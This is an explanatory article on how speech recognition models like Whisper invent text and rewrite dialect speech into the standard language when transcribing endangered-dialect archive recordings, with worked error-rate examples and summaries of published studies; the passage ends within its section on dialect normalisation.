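# Errors in machine transcripts of endangered dialects, and how archives can check them

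## Archives, endangered dialects and speech recognition

Sound archives hold many recordings of endangered dialects that nobody has transcribed. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, can now draft transcripts of them, but the drafts contain two kinds of error that are hard to catch. Sometimes the model outputs fluent words that nothing in the audio supports. Engineers call this hallucination, though "invented text" describes it better. The model also often replaces a speaker's dialect with the standard language, the variety with an established spelling and most of the written text. This is called dialect normalisation, and an example is turning Bavarian into Standard German. Both kinds of error read well, so an archivist who does not know the dialect has no obvious reason to doubt the transcript.

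A collection of recordings from Louisiana gives an idea of what could be lost. In 1935 the American linguist Lorenzo Dow Turner took more than 100 pounds of equipment to New Orleans to record speakers of Louisiana Creole, a French-based language that arose in the colony in the first half of the 18th century. A network of Black doctors found speakers for him and lent their waiting rooms, which had electricity and which the speakers trusted during segregation. Turner never analysed the recordings, but Oliver Mayeux, a linguist at the University of Cambridge, has now done so in a study that the press covered in October and November 2026. According to Nautilus' *Listen to the Earliest Known Recordings of a Nearly Dead American Language* (2026), no earlier recordings of the language are known. The New Orleans variety had died out by the 1950s. The recordings are part of a much larger body of Turner's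 work from the United States, Brazil and West Africa, which comprises 569 aluminium and lacquer discs and 83 wire recordings, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Dow Turner Collections*.

Mayeux told reporters that the recordings hold "far more linguistic diversity than the texts we relied upon until now". Some of that diversity is in small details that a transcriber can erase. For example, the French article and noun *la police* have fused in the Creole into a single noun, *lapolis*, "policemen". A transcriber who writes *la police* produces good, understandable French but removes the evidence of the fusion. The Creole also lacks gender and number agreement. French marks much of its agreement with silent letters, so a transcriber with French habits can add a plural *s* throughout without contradicting anything audible on the disc. Nautilus mentions no speech recognition in Mayeux's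 work, and human transcribers made this kind of mistake long before software did.

Whether such losses matter depends on the user. One of Turner's speakers, Odélia Edmond, recalls her husband's murder and how glad she was of it. A historian would find that story in a transcript in tidy French, but a linguist would not find her grammar there. The linguist needs a transcript with high fidelity, meaning one that closely preserves what the speaker said, including dialect words, grammar and sounds as well as the general meaning.

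An argument about a dialect can depend on small grammatical details. Wendte (2024), in *Louisiana Creole (Louisiana, USA)*, describes a variety from the north shore of Lake Pontchartrain. The only published article with grammatical data on this variety claimed that its verbs never change form, unlike those of most Louisiana Creole speakers today. Wendte is rechecking this claim against the only surviving body of recordings, which another linguist made in the 1990s, and so far the recordings do not appear to support it. If the transcripts had made the verb endings uniform, they could not be used to test the claim.

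### Why archives want machine transcripts

Himmelmann (2018) observes in *Meeting the transcription challenge* that a linguist with a supportive community can now compile and archive a large collection of recordings without much trouble, but that transcribing and translating it is harder. Without a transcript, nobody can search a recording for a surname or a word for a fishing net. Billings, McDonnell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Connecting Automated Speech Recognition to Transcription Practices* that recordings stay largely inaccessible to linguists and to people trying to revive the language until they are transcribed and translated.

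Access to a recording sometimes depends on its transcript. The 239 cassettes of interviews behind the Center for Louisiana Studies' *Dictionary of Louisiana Créole* go online only as staff finish transcribing them. In Australia, the custodian of the archive of Muruwari, an Aboriginal language, worked with researchers on 136 hours of tape that not everyone may hear. *Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (2022) describes software that transcribes only the English on the tapes, such as a fieldworker asking for the word for "tree", and leaves out the Muruwari. An authorised person skims that text and decides which recordings other people may work on. The software cut the time for transcribing the English by a modest 20%.

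The obstacle to doing all this by hand is labour. *How long is a piece of string?*, from PARADISEC, an Australian-based archive of endangered cultures, gives a rule of thumb of at least ten hours of work for each recorded hour of monologue and fifteen for conversation. This assumes the transcriber is fluent in the language and practised with the software. The work takes longer when the transcriber is neither. Prud’hommeaux, Jimerson and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation*, cite estimates of 40 hours for a transcript in words and 60 for one in individual speech sounds.

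Correcting a machine transcript can still take a lot of labour. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025), ten native speakers of Bambara, a language of Mali, spent a month correcting machine transcripts of 53 hours of speech. Each recorded hour took about 36 hours of work at home and about 30 in a supervised room, while professionals transcribing English typically need 3 to 6. Both Bambara figures are approximate, because the first assumes that everybody worked a standard eight-hour day and the second comes from three people on a single day. The work seems to have been slow because the transcribers had little training in written Bambara. Schools in Mali teach in French, two-thirds of the transcribers surveyed had studied written Bambara for less than three years, and they repeatedly had to decide how to spell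 what they heard.

*Easper* (Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PARADISEC holds over 21,000 hours of recordings in 1,400 languages, many without transcripts. At 40 hours of work per recorded hour, transcribing a tenth of the collection would take one full-time person more than 45 years. An archive with such a backlog usually has to choose between a machine transcript and none.

### Why dialects are hard, and who is left to ask

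A dialect often has no agreed spelling. Speakers of Louisiana Creole, also called Kouri-Vini, passed it on by word of mouth, and Fondas Kreyol's *Kouri-Vini* dates the first comprehensive spelling guide to 2016. Before then, two careful transcribers could easily have spelled the same sentence differently, and a model trained on both transcripts would have inconsistent examples to learn from.

Speech recognition models also have very little data to learn from. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues estimate that a typical endangered language has perhaps a handful of hours of transcribed speech and a few thousand words of text. They reported in 2021 that models trained on fewer than 20 hours of speech got more than 15 words in 100 wrong even in the best circumstances. Archives can now take a model trained on large languages and either apply it to the dialect without further training (zero-shot use) or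 train it further on a small set of transcribed recordings (fine-tuning). The model then carries over patterns from the large languages into its transcripts of the dialect.

The third difficulty, which is peculiar to dialects, is that you can't tell from the text alone whether a standard word in a transcript is what the speaker said or the model's substitute. A dialect and its standard language share much of their vocabulary, and speakers move between them. Even in the scripted stories that make up the data for *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), a dialect narrator sometimes gives way to a character who speaks Standard German. On the Muruwari tapes, by contrast, English and Muruwari are different enough for software to tell them apart from ten examples of each.

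How much of this an archive can put right depends on who still knows the dialect. Three situations need separate treatment.

- **Many speakers.** The archivist does not know the dialect, but plenty of other people do. Bavarian in a German archive is like this. The archive can pay someone to listen, and its problem is mostly one of budget.
- **Few speakers.** Only a small number of mostly elderly people remain. Seneca, an Indigenous language of western New York State and Ontario, had roughly 50 elderly first-language speakers when Prud'hommeaux and colleagues worked on it, and 100 or more people who had learnt it as a second language. An hour that one of those 50 spends correcting a draft is an hour not spent teaching or recording.
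- **No speakers.** Nobody alive grew up with the variety, as with the Creole of New Orleans. The recordings and older written descriptions are the only evidence.

It can be hard to tell whether a variety has few speakers or none. Mayeux and Wendte each looked for speakers of the north-shore variety and found none, though people there insisted to Wendte that some still use it. A variety may also have few or no speakers even when the language as a whole has more. Louisiana Creole has about 5,000 first-language speakers, by an estimate Wendte gives, and one of them could help a good deal with Turner's recordings. But the revival movement tends to follow the norms of Bayou Teche, in another part of the state, and a listener from there might normalise an unfamiliar New Orleans form, as a machine can, by mistaking it for a familiar one.

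### How speech recognition works

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) identifies the first machine to recognise speech as a 1920s toy, a celluloid dog called Radio Rex that jumped when sound energy at 500 hertz released a spring. Modern systems also start from the energy at particular frequencies, but they measure it much more finely.

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a convenient example because it is so widely used. Mahmudi and colleagues still recommend a small version of it to field linguists. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how it processes a recording. The software first converts the recording to 16,000 numbers per second and cuts it into 30-second segments. It then moves a 25-millisecond window along each segment in steps of 10 milliseconds, measuring the energy in 80 frequency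 bands at each position. This turns each segment into a grid of 3,000 columns and 80 rows. A neural network called the encoder condenses the grid into 1,500 lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. Each list describes the sound at that point, taking the rest of the segment into account.

At this stage, the encoder has produced only numbers. Models differ in how they turn these numbers into text, and this is probably the most important thing for an archive to know about them.

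Whisper has a text-generating decoder. This part of the model produces the transcript one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it predicts each token from the audio and from the tokens it has already written. If x is the audio and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens, the probability of the whole transcript is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

During training, the earlier tokens in this formula come from the correct human transcript, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto show. When the model transcribes a new recording, it has no correct transcript, so it predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any errors.

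Radford and colleagues wanted this dependence on text. They call the decoder an audio-conditional language model, and in training they sometimes gave it the transcript of the preceding segment, hoping it would learn to use context to resolve unclear audio. This makes sense for a language with a lot of text. French *parle* and *parlent* sound the same, for example, and a transcriber can only tell which to write from the surrounding words. But a model can also rely on context when it doesn't help. Early Whisper models tended to output plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking, because many transcripts on the web name the speaker. The team removed this behavior with a brief round of fine-tuning.

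The decoder also outputs a few special markers before any words. One gives the task, since the same model can either transcribe speech or translate it into English. Another gives the language, from a list of 99, or indicates that the segment contains no speech. The list has no entry for Bavarian or Louisiana Creole, so the model has to treat a Bavarian recording as some other language, in practice usually German.

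Radford and colleagues trained their speech recognition model on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the web. Of these, 117,000 hours covered 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. They removed transcripts that looked machine-made. They also used a filter to drop recordings whose transcripts were in a different language, unless the transcript was in English, in which case they kept the pair as an example of translation. Because this filter sorts by language, it would not reliably separate Bavarian speech with a Bavarian transcript from Bavarian speech with a Standard German one.

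The main alternative is a CTC model, short for connectionist temporal classification. It labels each short slice of audio with a character, or with a "blank" that stands for no character, and then a fixed rule merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. In the example from University of Notre Dame's *Speech and Writing* (2023), the labels d-o-o-o-g collapse to "dog". (The blank is there partly for double letters: "Bett" needs one between its two t's, or they would merge.) Many sequences of labels collapse to the same word, so the model adds up their probabilities. For an alignment a with one label for each of m slices,

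P(y | x) = Σ P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x) × … × P(aₘ | x), summed over every alignment a that collapses to y

Take three slices and the German word "da". Five alignments give that word: d-d-a, d-a-a, d-blank-a, d-a-blank and blank-d-a. Suppose the model assigns these probabilities:

| | d | a | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Slice 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Slice 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

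The alignment d-d-a then has probability 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168. The other four alignments have probabilities 0.280, 0.112, 0.080 and 0.021, so the total for "da" is 0.661.

Each factor in the CTC formula has only the audio after the bar, without y₁ or y₂, so a CTC model cannot use the words it has already written to predict the next one. Its errors tend to be misspellings and half-words that a reader can see are wrong. Some errors may still look plausible, because the encoder takes in the whole segment and can learn which sounds usually follow which. Engineers also often add a separate language model to clean up the output, which brings back the influence of earlier text. XLS-R, a Meta model that Mahmudi and colleagues recommend alongside Whisper, is usually fine-tuned with CTC.

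### Error rates, and what they compare

The usual measure of a transcript is its word error rate (WER). Someone lines up the machine's output with a human transcript of the same speech, the reference transcript, and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Prud'hommeaux and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs "Thus is an example of sentence" for "This is a short example sentence". The output has two wrong words, one missing and one extra, against a reference of six words, so the word error rate (WER) is 4/6, or 67%. Because extra words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. The character error rate (CER) is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. Mahmudi and colleagues prefer it for languages with unsettled spelling, because one unexpected letter does not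 make the whole word count as wrong, and because it approximates the number of keystrokes needed to correct the draft.

Both rates depend on the reference. A dialect transcript can reasonably be compared with either a dialect reference, which keeps the dialect forms, or a standard reference, which translates them into the standard language. *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* supplies both for about four hours of stories read aloud in the dialects of Bavaria's seven administrative regions. In the paper's test on these stories, a large version of Whisper produced output that sometimes matched the Standard German reference, sometimes followed the dialect, and was sometimes wrong.

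Suppose a Bavarian speaker says *Mia ham koa Geld ned ghabt*, "We had no money". The standard reference is *Wir haben kein Geld gehabt*. It has one word fewer, because Bavarian can negate twice and Standard German drops the *ned*. Here are three possible outputs, scored without regard to capitals:

| Output | WER, dialect reference | WER, standard reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mia ham koa Geld ned ghabt | 0% | 100% |
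| Wir haben kein Geld gehabt | 83% | 0% |
| Wir haben kein Gold gehabt | 100% | 20% |

The second output has four substitutions and one deletion against the six-word dialect reference, a word error rate of 5/6, but it matches the standard reference exactly. It could suit an archive that wants people to find the story, but not one that wants a record of Bavarian, because nearly all of the dialect is lost. The third output is worse because it changes what the family lacked to gold. Yet it scores far better against the standard reference than the first output, which has every word right.

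Counting characters lowers the error rates but doesn't solve the problem. The second output needs 12 changes to the 26 characters of the dialect reference, including spaces, which gives a character error rate (CER) of 46%. This rate gives no extra weight to the missing *ned*, the only difference that removes a piece of grammar outright.

Spelling differences can also raise the WER. Another transcriber might write the same Bavarian sentence as *Mir ham koa Göid net ghabt*. Scored against the first dialect version, this has a WER of 50%, even though neither transcriber misheard anything. Radford and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in standard languages, where formatting alone could inflate the error count, so they used a program to remove harmless differences from all text before scoring. This lowered the WER by up to half on several datasets. With a dialect, someone first has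 to decide which differences are harmless. Treating *ned* and *net* as one word is probably safe, but treating *mia* and *wir* as one word hides the normalisation that the archive wanted to measure.

A published error rate for "German dialects" is hard to interpret without knowing which reference transcript the researchers used, and it applies only to their recordings. An archive can't calculate a rate for its own tapes without a human transcript, and it turned to automatic speech recognition because it didn't have one. If many people speak the dialect, the archive can commission a transcript of a sample, but nobody who grew up speaking the Creole of New Orleans is left to write one.

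## When the model writes words nobody said

The word error rate also counts all wrong words alike, which is a problem even for archives that can calculate it. In one home recording somebody said "ripped ocean jumper", and a large version of Whisper output "Thank you." Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) report this example in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, from their tests of 20 models. The word error rate is 100%, as it would be for "ript oshen jumpa". But a reader would see that "ript oshen jumpa" was wrong and could probably recover the words by saying them aloud, whereas "Thank you" gives no sign that anything is missing.

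Researchers usually separate invented text from mishearing by asking whether the words sound like anything on the recording. *HALAS* (2026), a dataset of such errors, marks text that has "no phonetic correspondence" to the audio. By that test, a small Whisper model only misheard when it turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" That transcript's word error rate is 75%, not far below the rate for "Thank you".

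### Why weak audio produces fluent text

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, separates what the audio and the earlier text each contribute to a prediction by Whisper's decoder:

P(next word | audio, text so far) ∝ P(audio | next word, text so far) × P(next word | text so far)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the audio fits a candidate word, and the second measures how often that word follows the text so far. Whisper doesn't calculate the two factors separately, so the formula is a simplification, but it shows what happens as a recording gets worse.

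Suppose a speaker on the English coast says "we went down to the staithe", using a regional word for a landing stage. Suppose also that in the training text, "we went down to the" continues with "shop" 64% of the time, "shore" 35% and "staithe" 1%. Clear audio might fit "staithe" 500 times better than "shore" and 1,000 times better than "shop". Muffled audio might fit it only 5 and 10 times better. If a passing lorry drowns the word out, all three fit equally well. The model's probabilities would then be:

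| Audio | staithe | shore | shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88% | 6% | 6% |
| Muffled | 7% | 49% | 44% |
| Drowned out | 1% | 35% | 64% |

In the last row the audio contributes nothing, so the percentages are those of the training text. The middle row is a bigger problem for dialects. The audio still fits the right word better, but the model gets it wrong because a rare word needs clearer audio than a common one.

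When a segment contains no speech, the correct transcript is empty, so the decoder has to stop before it outputs a word. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) argues that Whisper is worst at stopping because it was trained to produce fluent text. Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and OpenAI's software discards the text if this exceeds 0.6. But the estimate isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same decoder that generates the text, as *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out.

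Tests of two models support this account. For *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) generated 700 artificial recordings in which one word was unexpected but sounded like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where the context suggested "white rice". Whisper produced the more likely word in 153 of them (22%), and Qwen2-Audio, which attaches a large language model to Whisper's encoder, did so in 251 (36%). The team designed the sentences to cause this error, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary speech, but they show that context can override a word that is on the recording. The decoder may not be the only cause, since the team also found signs of this bias in the encoder.

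In the other experiment, *Calm-Whisper* (2025) switched off, one at a time, the 20 components that Whisper's decoder uses to refer back to the text it has already produced. Switching off one cut the rate of invented text on city noise by more than 30%. Switching off any of 12 others raised it, so the problem can't be fixed simply by making the decoder ignore its own output.

Whisper can output words for a sound that isn't speech even when information inside the model distinguishes that sound from speech. Glazer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the decoder's internal numbers, using 400 recordings of speech and 400 of other sounds for which Whisper had output coherent words. At most of the layers they tested, the classifier separated speech from non-speech perfectly.

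### Stock phrases and loops

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files that contained no speech, only animal noises, city sounds, white noise or silence. The model output words for 40.3% of them. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of these outputs, and the ten most common made up more than half. The model also produced "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit line from a subtitling website.

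These phrases come from the subtitles of web videos, which formed part of the training data. Whisper probably learned to associate them with music and silence because subtitlers often put them over the closing music or silence of a video. Zolkepli's list of 40,891 invented phrases in 100 languages includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching". An archivist can learn to spot such phrases because they are out of place in, for example, an interview about herring fishing. But about a third of the inventions that Barański and colleagues collected appeared only once, so no list could have included them in advance.

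The length of the audio mattered more than the kind of sound. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of their files to different lengths, Whisper output words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second ones. The same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

They then took 80 speech recordings, each about ten seconds long, that Whisper had transcribed correctly, and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected invented text in 0.3% of the results with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, and 44.5% with thirty seconds. Plain silence was almost as harmful as noise. A long pause in an interview could therefore spoil the transcript around it, even if the speech on either side is clear.

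Most of the errors in the padded recordings were loops, in which the model keeps repeating a phrase. Once the text so far contains the same phrase three times, a fourth copy becomes the most predictable continuation. Zolkepli tested for looping on 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase repeats a known number of times. In the worst 5% of clips, Whisper's faster "turbo" version output at least 18 times as many repeats as the recording contained. The full large-v3 version did not have this problem at the same cutoff.

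Missing audio can also start a loop. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) blanked out short stretches of English recordings, leaving gaps like those a damaged tape might have. Of the 51,797 extra words Whisper produced from the altered recordings, 86% were in loops.

### Why the published rates differ

In September 2026 Zolkepli published a test of several Whisper versions on 1,810 clips without speech. The set had 42 clips of room tone (the faint background sound of a quiet room), 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds. Every version from OpenAI produced text for every clip, though sometimes only a full stop. The table counts only outputs with words and shows large-v3's results alongside those from other tests of that version.

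| Test | Audio | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 mixed sounds and silence | 40.3% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 other sounds | 89.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 800 environmental sounds | 44.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,732 city sounds | 76.1% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 8,621 other sounds | 21.4% |

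The rates of 89.9% and 21.4% come from different selections of the same sound library, but settings probably explain much of the gap. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala kept the filter that discards text when the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6, while Zolkepli's results appear to be unfiltered. Some of the figures are also rough, because each clip of room tone counts for 2.4 percentage points and some of the music may contain singing. A claim such as "Whisper invents text on 40% of silence" therefore applies only to the version, settings and sounds tested.

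How often the model invents words also depends on how the recordings have been cut. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips whose transcripts had long loops of repeated text, or words where separate software detected no speech. These errors appeared in 54.7% of clips in a collection of uncut YouTube audio, but in only 0.41% in a collection of podcasts and YouTube videos already cut down to the speech. Researchers usually test models on audio that has been cut this way, but an archive's tapes are more like the uncut audio, with pauses, interruptions and tape left running at the end of a reel.

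A model that outputs no text more often can also miss real speech. Zolkepli also tested a Whisper version that a Malaysian group had trained partly on audio without speech. This version output words for only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it left out the speech entirely in 58% of the clips with repeated words. An archive that judged models only by how much text they invented would choose this one and lose things people had said.

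### Invented text in real speech

Most interview segments contain speech, so the rates for empty audio don't apply to them. The best-known study of audio with speech dates from 2023 and was published as *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). The researchers sent 13,140 interview segments, each about a sentence long, to OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

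The team ran every segment twice because they expected invented text to change between runs. They then hand-checked the segments where the two outputs differed and were longer than the human transcript. For "pick the bread and peanut butter", one run added an instruction about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other added one about egg wash.

They confirmed invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. If each run is counted separately, it appeared in 312 of 26,280 transcriptions, or 1.2%, the source of the often-quoted "about 1%". The team classed 38% of these 312 as harmful. Some described violence, and others added names, family relationships or illnesses. In one case, the model added "Caterham Avenue Chicago" to a speaker's description of a deck with a roof. Invented names may be the worst kind for an archive, because anyone searching the transcripts for a name or a street would find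 them among the real ones.

The count is probably too low, because the method misses any invented text that came out the same in both runs. Whisper has also changed since then. When the team repeated the test on the 187 segments in December 2023, Whisper still invented text in only 12. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented none on the same segments, but the comparison favours them because the team had chosen segments where Whisper failed.

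Pauses seem to explain some of the invented text. It appeared in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from other speakers. Silence or background noise made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia, compared with 15% for the others. Within the aphasia group, however, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence or noise than the rest (42.4% compared with 40.6%), so something besides pauses must also matter.

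One possible cause is the way people speak. Sridhar and Wu (2025), in *J-j-j-just Stutter*, tested Whisper on 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. They also compared two runs and checked the suspicious outputs by hand. The large-v2 version invented text in 14% of stuttered clips and 3.3% of fluent ones. The rate was highest, at 22.6%, for clips with repeated sounds, as in "j-j-just". The newer large-v3 version reduced that rate to 6.9%, and the rate for all stuttered clips to 2.9%.

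When large-v2 invented words, it tended to output "thank you" or a block of unrelated text, while large-v3 often added just a word or two to finish an incomplete sentence. Large-v3's inventions are rarer but harder to notice, because they fit what the speaker was saying. Large-v3 also tidied up real speech, writing "so just" where large-v2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just".

The number of inserted words also varies with the speaker's accent. Ginjala and colleagues counted the extra words that models inserted when transcribing read English sentences, as a share of the words in the reference. Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.62% on 511 sentences by speakers with Indian accents, but less than 1% for American and Canadian accents. Nearly half of the extra words were small additions that completed a phrase, and 43% were loops. About 9% changed the meaning, as when "you should just grow sea monkeys" became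 "we should just go and see what happens". Whisper's medium-sized model inserted only 1.53% on the same sentences, so the largest model doesn't always insert the fewest words.

Atwany and colleagues looked for a general pattern behind such differences. They took up to 1,000 examples from each of several English datasets and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each output with its reference. Their "hallucination error rate" is the share of examples it classed as hallucinations. For large-v3, this was 0.3% on audiobooks, 10.1% on meetings and 15.8% on recordings made at home.

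They also measured how far each dataset lay from the audiobooks by comparing, layer by layer, the average internal representations that a model produced for the two sets of recordings. This distance, which they call distribution shift, had a correlation of 0.91 with the rise in the hallucination error rate, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. So invented text increases fairly steadily as speech becomes less like a clearly read English audiobook.

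The individual rates are less certain than the trend. Using only the text, GPT-4o mini agreed with a human annotator on 60% of a sample of badly wrong outputs, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%.

### Other kinds of model

An archive might avoid invented words by using a CTC model, which has no text-generating decoder, but it may get more errors overall. For *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues recorded ten people aged 65 or over talking to a chatbot in Dutch. For the greeting *goedemiddag*, "good afternoon", a CTC-type model output *goede midda*, which any Dutch reader can correct. Whisper models output *ik ben benieuwd*, "I am curious", and *voor de wereld*, "for the world". Overall, the CTC-type model got 36% of words wrong, against 6% for Whisper large-v3.

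Atwany and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Models without a text-generating decoder generally had fewer hallucinations relative to their total errors, but they made so many errors that they didn't always have fewer hallucinations overall. On the home recordings, one such model, HuBERT, had a hallucination error rate of 14.3%, slightly below large-v3's 15.8%, although its word error rate was almost twice as high. On meetings, its hallucination error rate was 29.5%, nearly three times large-v3's. Some of these apparent hallucinations may be badly garbled words that a judge working only from text classed as unrelated to the speech.

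In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched two English models for the point at which the output stops following the audio. One was a CTC model and the other was a transducer, which combines an encoder with a small network that tracks the text so far. Each encoder processes the sound in 17 or 18 successive blocks, and the team bypassed one block at a time.

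Bypassing a middle block made little difference, but bypassing the last one destroyed the transcript. In the CTC model, almost no output still shared four consecutive words with the reference. That model produced garbled strings such as "yeah qra lack deonateed air li he gter", and the transducer mostly got stuck in loops. A language model used as a judge found no fluent fabrication in any of 354 outputs from the team's various interventions.

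This limits what the experiment can explain. The last block is necessary for a transcript that follows the audio, but losing it produces obvious gibberish rather than a fluent phrase like "Thank you". Fluent invention must need something more. A strong text-generating decoder is the obvious candidate, although Sayed and colleagues didn't test one. The 354 outputs also include 120 from bypassing a middle block, which is unlikely to cause many errors. Both models also fabricated fluent text without any intervention, though rarely. The transducer once turned a sentence about birds that "still look like a dinosaur" into one about a woman and "a diamond sword".

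Newer models often pair an encoder with a large language model, and Ginjala and colleagues found that this need not lead to more inserted words. On Indian-accented English, all five such models in their test inserted fewer than 3.1% extra words, while Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.62%. But in tests by Atwany and colleagues on court recordings, the older Qwen2-Audio, also of this type, had a hallucination error rate of 37.1%, against 15.4% for large-v3. Evidently an archive can't infer much from the fact that a model uses a language model, and has to look at results for that particular model.

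### What applies to old field recordings

None of these studies tested old recordings of elderly people speaking an endangered dialect. The finding most likely to apply to such recordings is that Whisper outputs text for stretches without speech. It did so for silence and for every type of sound that Barański and colleagues tried, and there is no reason to expect disc crackle or tape recorder hum to be different.

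The evidence on age is thinner. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that the very elderly may be at greater risk because they may pause and hesitate more. In their data, age had no clear effect after they accounted for pauses and other factors. Older speakers could still trigger more inventions by pausing more. In the Dutch study, a Whisper model turned one person's *gaat wel*, "it's okay", into "thank you cordially for watching and until next time". The study covers just over 11 minutes of speech, which is too little to estimate how often such errors occur.

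The closest case to a dialect archive is a set of interviews with Chinese New Zealanders aged 65 and over, who mixed English with Cantonese and the related variety Taishanese. Wong, Wong She and colleagues (2026) ran Whisper on these interviews in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research*. One man said "go to hell" in both varieties, roughly *nei heoi sei laa* in Cantonese. With the language set to English, two versions of Whisper transcribed this as "New Zealand or New Zealand". The smallest version produced "did you ever sleep? Was, you know, did you see that?"

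Wong and colleagues call both results hallucinations, but "New Zealand" sounds a little like the Cantonese. By the stricter definition it is a mishearing, in which the model replaced unfamiliar sounds with a familiar name. The two errors will often be hard to tell apart in dialect recordings, because a speaker's words may resemble words in the standard language without being the same. The study's only reference transcript covers nine and a half minutes, which is too short to show how often either error occurs.

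It is reasonable to expect models to invent more text for dialect speech than for standard speech, but this is an inference from English results on accents and on the link between hallucination and distribution shift. Older recordings raise a further concern, because digitising a tape or disc at the wrong speed changes both its pitch and its speed. Atwany and colleagues found that changing either one raised the hallucination error rates of Whisper and similar models more than white noise did. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on real archive material.

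### The numbers in a large collection

An archive with 1,000 hours of recordings has 120,000 segments of 30 seconds. If 1% of them contain invented text, 1,200 segments are affected. If 38% of those are harmful, as in the study by Koenecke and colleagues, 456 segments contain an invented death, relative, illness or something similar.

These figures show only the rough scale of the problem, and the true number could be several times higher or lower. The segments that Koenecke and colleagues used averaged ten seconds, so a 30-second segment has about three chances to contain invented words. If each chance is 1% and they are independent, the rate per segment is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, which gives roughly 3,600 affected segments. If 5% of the segments contain no speech and Whisper outputs words for 40% of those, that adds another 2,400. A newer model with a rate of 0.1% per segment would leave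 only 120.

Even 1,200 segments with invented text are hard to find among 120,000. If an archivist picks 100 segments at random and has someone who knows the dialect check them against the audio, the chance that none contains invented text, at a rate of 1%, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

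## When the model rewrites dialect as the standard language

Dialect normalisation is so common that it can make a whole transcript look consistent. In a sample of dialect stories from Bavaria, 96% of sentences contain at least one word whose sound or ending differs from Standard German, and Whisper changed about three-quarters of these words to their standard forms. An archivist who checks 100 random segments may miss invented text because it is rare, but any sample will include normalised words. These look like ordinary German to someone who reads only the transcript.

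### Why the standard form wins

Normalisation, like invented text, depends on how the audio and the earlier text combine in a prediction. Take *koa*, Bavarian for "no", in the sentence *Mia ham koa Geld ned ghabt*. The Standard German form is *kein*. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the recording fits *koa* four times better than *kein*, but that *kein* is 200 times more likely in that position in the text the model learned from. The odds of *kein* against *koa* are then

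P(kein | audio, text so far) ÷ P(koa | audio, text so far) = 1/4 × 200 = 50

The model scores the standard form 50 times higher than the dialect form, *koa*, even though the sound fits *koa* better. It would output *koa* only if the recording fit that form more than 200 times better than the standard one.

Clear audio was enough to stop "staithe" being transcribed as "shore", because the two words sound nothing alike. It may not stop *koa* being transcribed as *kein*, the standard form of the same word. The training data probably include Bavarians saying *koa* with subtitles that read *kein*. From such pairs a model learns that *kein* can sound like *koa*, so even a perfect recording of *koa* fits *kein* fairly well.

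The odds also depend on what the model has already written. After *Wir haben*, the standard *kein* is the obvious continuation. After *Mia ham*, *kein* might be only twice as likely as *koa*, which makes the odds of *kein* 1/4 × 2, or 2 to 1 in favour of *koa*. One standard word near the start of a segment can therefore make the model more likely to write the words after it in the standard language.

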